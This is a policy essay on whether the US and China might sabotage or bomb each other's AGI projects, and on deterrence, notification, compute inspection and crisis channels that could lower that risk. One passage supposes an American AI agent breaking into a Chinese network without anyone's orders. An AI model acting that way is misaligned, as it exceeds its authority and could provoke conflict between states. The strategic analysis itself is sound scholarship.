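A government would need strong beliefs about AI before it risked an attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, and also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its advantage for a long time.

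These beliefs describe the kind of power shift most likely to lead to war, one that is large, fast and lasting, with a great deal at stake in later years.

If leaders were 50 per cent sure of each of the four beliefs and treated them as independent, they would put the chance that all four were true at about 6 per cent. But someone who accepts one is likely to accept the others, because a recursion would make all four more plausible. Opinion within a government could therefore change quickly if its advisers came to believe in a recursion.

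Even a frightened government would have to weigh the risk of domination by a rival against the dangers of attacking. Suppose its leaders count domination as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 300. The table shows how likely they would have to consider domination for each kind of attack to be worthwhile. All the numbers are invented.

| Attack | Chance that it leads to nuclear war | Chance that it prevents domination | Likelihood of domination above which it pays |
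|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Bombing | 20% | 50% | Never |
| Covert sabotage | 1% | 50% | 6% |
| Covert sabotage | 1% | 10% | 30% |

Covert sabotage can make sense to leaders who are only mildly worried, even if it usually fails, but bombing makes sense only to leaders who are fairly sure that the danger is real and that bombing would stop it. Whether an attack makes sense also depends on how bad they think domination by the rival would be. If they considered it as bad as a nuclear war, bombing with a 50 per cent chance of success would make sense once they thought domination was more than 40 per cent likely.

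### Would AI end mutual nuclear vulnerability?

The belief that AGI would give a state decisive military power is the hardest to justify between nuclear-armed states. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect defence against its missiles. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions.

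An attack meant to destroy every missile would have to be extremely reliable. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 missiles, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be only about 5 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each missile, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one survived.

If Fearon is right, a state that fell far behind in AI could still deter an invasion. It might lose markets, influence and conventional battles, but those losses are a weaker reason than invasion to risk a nuclear war. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or turn a society against itself. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little to reduce either danger once similar models were widely available.

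A government that attacked because it feared AI would one day cancel out its nuclear forces would risk nuclear war now to avoid a danger that may never arrive.

### Beliefs, ambiguity and speed

Fearon's argument calms a crisis only if leaders accept it. Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A disarming strike may be impossible, but a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of one may still attack. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also warns in the collection of an "imperative to strike first" in that situation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

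Kreps sees the long uncertainty before AGI as the most dangerous period, so she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. It would shorten that period and give both sides a shared idea of the risks. She also expects a mature AGI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding. Brundage disagrees because he thinks companies and governments in a hurry will cut corners on safety and security, and that the resulting accidents and misuse could lead to conflict.

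Kreps's argument supports transparency better than it supports speed. A fast race shortens the period of uncertainty, but it also makes power shift faster, which leaves less time to bargain over the shift. Transparency can help at any speed, although it will not reassure a rival if what it reveals is alarming. Competition may also make governments less willing to be open just when Kreps would want them to be.

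In the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He asked whether it was better to inform policymakers fully about what such systems might do or to say little and hope that the systems brought stability when they arrived. He wrote that most people would choose to inform them, but that the case isn't airtight.

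This dilemma is especially acute for advocates of MAIM. Their plan depends on governments believing that superintelligence would be decisive, which is one of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack. Delaney even says it would be sensible for people who favour MAIM to make China more worried about a race. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor alternative, because they can read the companies' forecasts and might suddenly believe them in a crisis. It would be better to tell leaders how uncertain the forecasts are, including the reasons to think that nuclear deterrence would survive.

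### What people did in RAND's exercise

RAND has used role-play to study how American officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser.

The meeting began with an intelligence report that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Players had to discuss the options their staffs presented and recommend a course of action. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's direct help.

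Players kept returning to whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company had really built what it claimed. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first state to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage, and what it could do with that advantage. Many favoured more investment, looser energy regulation and company access to sensitive or classified data.

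Players' beliefs about AGI affected how much risk they would accept. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that was fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Players' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might destabilise relations with China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI safety were readier to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

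This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument and Mueller's emphasis on belief, but it is weak evidence of how a real government would decide. RAND ran only one scenario, six times, and told the players that China was racing to AGI, which a real government would first have to establish. None of the players would have suffered the consequences of a war. They also gave their advice in a single meeting, whereas a president could wait for more intelligence or telephone Beijing.

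The exercise is more useful for showing what officials would argue about than for predicting what they would do. Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. This suggests that the definition could affect policy in a crisis.

### Proposals from Washington think tanks

In August 2026 the think tank CNAS published a report by Jacob Stokes that discusses attacking Chinese AI projects. It divides the US-China competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes treats military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI as an extreme and very dangerous last resort, but he thinks the US government should consider them in the worst circumstances, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Officials would have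 to work out which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

The pressure to attack would probably peak when one state is close to AGI, because bombing would achieve much less once copies of the model existed. But the evidence would also be most ambiguous then.

Much of the CNAS report argues against panic. It says that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and do so more efficiently than by other means. CNAS sees five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, control of information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political upheaval. At least two of these could hurt the country that built AGI first.

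CNAS's formal recommendations also stop well short of an attack. It wants the United States to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends opening diplomatic channels on AGI and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, since a government prepared to do that would have less reason to bomb it.

A think tank can recommend an exercise without any government intending to act on the result. Armed forces plan for many wars they never expect to fight, so even an official plan to strike Chinese data centres would not show that a president wanted to use it. Publishing the idea may still have an effect, because Chinese analysts read American reports and cannot be sure which ones American officials take seriously.

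### Do the two governments think this way?

American policy so far has been to build more computing power. Defense.info reports that the US Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for expanding it across the armed forces and treats it as a resource for fighting wars. Congress has created an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which must report by January 2027. Neither step is a policy of attacking foreign AI projects. According to Mazarr, American officials and company leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, which gives them little reason to consider an attack.

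China would have more reason to consider such an attack, because it is behind. But Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts do not think their country is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. They regard the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use across the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also expect China's openly available models to win influence abroad even if American ones are more capable.

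CNAS reaches a similar but less settled conclusion. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

This is fairly good evidence that Beijing is not close to ordering an attack. Official statements alone are weak evidence, since a government planning sabotage would hardly announce it. Beijing's interest in applying AI throughout the economy is stronger evidence, because leaders who thought a rival's next model might end their independence would probably have other priorities.

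Chinese scepticism about superintelligence has drawbacks, however. If Beijing doesn't believe it would be decisive, China has no reason to threaten sabotage, so MAIM gives the United States no reason to hold back. If Chinese leaders changed their minds late, after a striking American advance, they might think they had only weeks to act and no agreed way to discuss the problem with Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

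Delaney thinks it would be much easier for China to attack American AI sites if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars already under way, which supports his view. In a war over Taiwan, the risk of escalation would deter attacks on data centres much less than it does now, and a government that treats computing power as a military resource could expect its enemy to target those data centres.

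## What lowers the pressure to strike first?

Neither the United States nor China seems close to attacking the other's AI projects, but both could take steps now that would make an attack less tempting if that changed. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller groups these steps into three strategies, all of which armed forces have tried. A state can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation severe enough that an attack wouldn't be worth it, or use reassurance and rewards to make not attacking more attractive.

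### Making an attack fail

In the early 1950s the US Air Force planned to fly many of its nuclear bombers from overseas bases in wartime. A RAND study led by Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1954 that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy much of the force at those bases. It recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling, and the air force largely took this advice. From 1960 the navy also sent missile submarines to sea, where the Soviet Union could not reliably find them.

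Fearon expects nuclear states to keep finding ways to protect their forces, even against AGI. In a footnote to his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep some submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if AI made them easy to find at sea. But he warns that some countermeasures would create new dangers.

For AI projects, Mueller lists active defences, concealment, hardening, and spare capacity, which could be partly in allied countries. These measures are expensive, and the owner pays for most of them before knowing whether anyone will attack. They may also achieve little if they leave gaps. A concrete roof may stop a drone but won't stop a hacker or someone bribing an engineer. If five data centres draw power from one substation, an attacker can target the substation instead of each data centre.

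Protection also works poorly against attacks in which the attacker loses almost nothing. Suppose success is worth 50 units to the attacker. If it loses 20 units by launching a missile strike, whether or not the strike succeeds, the strike makes sense only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If it loses only 1 unit by launching a cyberattack, that attack makes sense at any chance above 2 per cent. Spreading out data centres is therefore more likely to discourage bombing than hacking.

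In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a resilience strategy called AGI Rideout. In Cold War language, a force with second-strike capability could "ride out" an attack. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. They present it as a way for the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open however AI develops, rather than as a way to win the race or slow it down.

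The strategy lowers the pressure to attack on both sides. A resilient AI industry gives a rival less reason to attack the United States. Being able to counter a rival's weapons gives the United States less reason to attack the rival, because a government that expects to withstand a foreign AGI can let it be built. Unlike MAIM, the strategy does not depend on knowing how close the other side is to AGI. Its weakness is that nobody can design a defence against a weapon that does not exist yet. Backup communications and well-hidden nuclear forces would help against many threats, but much of the other preparation would be guesswork.

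The nuclear analogy is also imperfect because, unlike a submarine, a data centre that survives an attack can't be used to strike back. Its continued operation makes the attack less useful, but any retaliation has to come from other forces.

Unfinished protection can even add to the pressure to strike first. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" because it was moving uranium enrichment into a plant under a mountain at Fordow, which Israeli bombs might not reach. This was an argument for attacking soon, though Israel did not attack that year. A country that announced a five-year plan to harden its data centres would give its rivals the same argument. It would be better to build protection into new sites from the start.

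### Making an attack costly

Threatening retaliation is often cheaper than protecting everything, especially for a state that already has powerful armed forces. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage a large attack on American AI, and crippling such a big industry with missiles would require a large attack rather than a few small strikes. China's forces offer it similar protection. But hardly anyone would believe a threat by either country to start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run.

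Threats of smaller punishments are easier to believe, but the punishments may not hurt enough to deter an attack. Answering an attack on a data centre by attacking one of the attacker's looks fair, but a state that is losing the race might welcome the exchange, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

Deniable sabotage weakens the threat of retaliation further. Suppose a state would gain 30 by sabotaging a project and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the victim is 90 per cent likely to identify the culprit and 80 per cent likely to respond, the expected loss is 72, and the sabotage is not worthwhile. A subtler attack might lower those chances to 30 and 50 per cent, which would reduce the expected loss to 15 and make the sabotage worthwhile.

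A victim that compensated by retaliating on weaker evidence would often be wrong, because large clusters frequently break down without being attacked. Suppose one serious failure in 1,000 is sabotage, and investigators recognise 95 per cent of sabotage but also wrongly suspect it in 1 per cent of ordinary failures. Out of 1,000 failures, they would suspect sabotage in about 11, and probably only one of those would be an attack.

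Better ways of tracing attacks would help with both problems. Mueller calls them unequivocally desirable, which is nearly right, but tracing a cyberattack may require spying inside the rival's networks, and the rival could mistake that for preparation to attack. He also notes that an attack small enough to hide may do less damage, so the attacks that are hardest to deter are often the ones a country can most easily withstand.

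### Giving notice of military exercises

Threats have little effect on a government that expects peace to ruin it, as Japan's did in 1941. Reassurance is meant to change that expectation, or at least to prevent false alarms. Governments can mistake a large military exercise for preparation to attack, or dismiss real preparation as an exercise, as Israel did in 1973. European states, the United States and Canada tried to reduce this confusion by agreeing to announce their exercises in advance.

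| Agreement | Exercises that required notice | Notice period | When states had to invite observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Never; invitations were voluntary |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | At least 17,000 troops |
| Vienna Document, from 1992 | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

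Under the Stockholm Document, a state could not hold an exercise of more than 75,000 troops without announcing it at least a year ahead. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection, and the other state had to accept up to three a year. American officers carried out the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

Advance notice helps because observers can compare what they see with what was announced. If a government announces that 15,000 troops will train for ten days in May, and that is what happens, its neighbours can relax. If 60,000 arrive, or the troops stay into June, the neighbours have a warning they would not have had without the notice.

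The system depended on states acting in good faith. Neither document required advance notice of snap exercises, which are called without warning the troops involved. Russia held one with about 150,000 troops in February 2014 as it seized Crimea. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, 300 short of the number that would have required them to invite observers, and NATO governments believed the true number was much higher. When Ukraine used the Vienna Document in February 2022 to ask Russia to explain its buildup, Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours. It later stopped supplying its yearly military data.

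None of this stopped the invasion. Russia's silence was at least informative, because a government with nothing to hide could easily have replied.

### Giving notice of training runs

Governments could tell one another before a company starts a very large training run. The European Union already requires companies to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

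These thresholds would be far too low for a treaty between the leading AI powers. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. At this rate Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, would pass 10^26 operations in about two days. A 42-day notice period would be about 20 times as long as that training run.

A much higher threshold would avoid a flood of notices, but governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, perhaps to an eighth of its original level within two years.

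Another difference is that troops go home after an exercise, whereas a training run leaves behind a model that may be more capable than any before it. Notice of a run could therefore give a worried rival a deadline for attacking. Notice would be more reassuring if the owner also, for example, let the rival test the finished model or accepted limits on how it would use the model.

### Inspecting compute

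In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how much training a company had done without taking its model away. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The company would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints matched it. To make sure the record was genuine, they could repeat short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trusted.

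Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and is secretly using 2 per cent of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 150 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one chip used in that run. The sample would not cover undeclared chips, so Shavit's scheme also requires tracking chips from the factory onwards. This would be hard in China, where Huawei makes its own chips and others are smuggled in.

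Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, reject the popular idea of an AI version of the IAEA because inspecting AI could expose so many secrets. They argue that nuclear inspection is less intrusive because an inspector at a power station learns little about the host country's tanks and aircraft.

One proposed alternative is an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree that military AI should carry distinguishing features, such as its own hardware, watermarks or safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as keeping access to valuable markets. The weakness of this plan is that a government that wanted to cheat would leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a system is civilian.

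Their objection applies more to rules about how a state uses AI than to rules about how much compute it has. A fingerprint on a chip can help establish the size of a training run but reveals little about the model's purpose, so it would not reassure a rival worried about that purpose.

### Sharing gains and risks

Rewards can also make restraint more attractive. Mueller thinks they work best when they keep coming but depend on good behaviour, so that a state always has something to lose. North Korea received fuel oil on these terms while it froze its reactor. The country leading in AI could offer its rival a steady supply of chips or access to its best models. Either would narrow the expected gap between them, but chips would also add to the rival's capabilities, which the leading country might later regret.

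Mazarr also suggests that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. A pledge would still make an attack more embarrassing, and a government that had no plan to attack would lose nothing by pledging.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explain why restraint is hard even when both sides would benefit from it. In the simplest model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does. Repeated dealings make the competition worse here, though they often make cooperation easier in other settings. Cooperation becomes more plausible when Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread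 to dangerous groups.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In the last column, any sabotage lowers both states' payoffs by an extra 3, perhaps because it makes them cut corners on safety.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff to this state | Payoff with the shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Sabotages | Holds back | 12 | 9 |
| Holds back | Sabotages | 2 | −1 |
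| Sabotages | Sabotages | 5 | 2 |

Without the shared loss, a state always does better to sabotage its rival. The shared loss makes holding back the better choice if the state expects its rival to hold back too, but it still prefers sabotage if it expects to be sabotaged. The two states are then in much the same position as Schelling's householder and burglar, and reassurance can help prevent sabotage.

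### When one measure undermines another

Dispersing data centres protects them but gives inspectors and satellites more places to watch. Dispersed sites need not be secret, however, which eases this trade-off. Satellites could count the superpowers' missile silos, but each side had hundreds of hardened silos, and for years neither could expect to destroy the other's. More accurate missiles with several warheads later made the silos vulnerable, so countries that reveal their AI sites may have to keep improving the sites' protection. A country that declared 50 well-separated sites could still be both easier to verify and harder to disarm than a country with five secret ones.

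Inspection may help an attacker choose targets. The locations of the largest AI sites are usually public already, so the main danger is that inspectors would learn where the cooling, power and security are weakest. Instruments that measure power use or read chip records would reveal less than inspectors would learn by walking around the building. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the 2025 bombing suggests that a country should accept inspection or monitoring before it expects an attack.

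The choice of location involves a grimmer trade-off between deterrence and civilian safety. Mueller notes that a state could make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, since an attack would then be more likely to escalate. A remote site would spare civilians, but a rival's leaders might be more willing to consider bombing it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Remote siting is still the better choice, because the deterrent value of nearby civilians is uncertain and they would die if deterrence failed.

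Strong defences may also look like preparation for a race to superintelligence. Mueller points out that most ways of protecting AI provide little offensive power, so they should alarm a rival less than new missiles would. Advocates of MAIM worry instead that better protection makes sabotage less likely to work. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily leave its data centres exposed to reassure China, because several private companies control so many sites. Doing so would also expose the sites to everyone else. Protecting them and giving notice of what happens in them seems safer.

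### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and again at the White House in September. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

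US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China talks on AI might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. In Root's model, shared risks like these make cooperation possible. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also quotes a Chinese spokesman who welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

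In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

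Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent is therefore the only source in these accounts for the more specific military commitment. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the commitment would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

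It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments may count that as the exchange, but these accounts of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue. Three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, a move Beijing opposed.

### What a crisis channel can do

A direct line is most useful when a government has to explain a sudden event before its rival misreads it. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

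An AI channel could do the same if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without anyone's orders, or if a fault at a Chinese data centre looked like American sabotage. The message would not prove anything by itself, since a government behind an attack would also call it an accident. But it could allow time for an investigation, especially if it arrived before the other side discovered the problem.

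Governments sometimes cut such contacts when they most need them. The United States and China have held talks on avoiding accidents at sea under a 1998 agreement. The meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An AI channel would be more dependable if both governments agreed in advance to keep it open during a dispute and tested it regularly.

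A crisis channel can do much less about a slow shift in power. If China feared that American AI would leave it far weaker in five years, there might be no incident to report or misunderstanding to correct. Washington could send a reassuring message, but a future president could ignore it, which is the usual commitment problem. A frank message might make matters worse by confirming how far ahead the United States was.

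Longer talks could help if they addressed the cause of the shift, for example by limiting the largest clusters or giving both countries access to the same models. Bessent's published list of topics includes neither.
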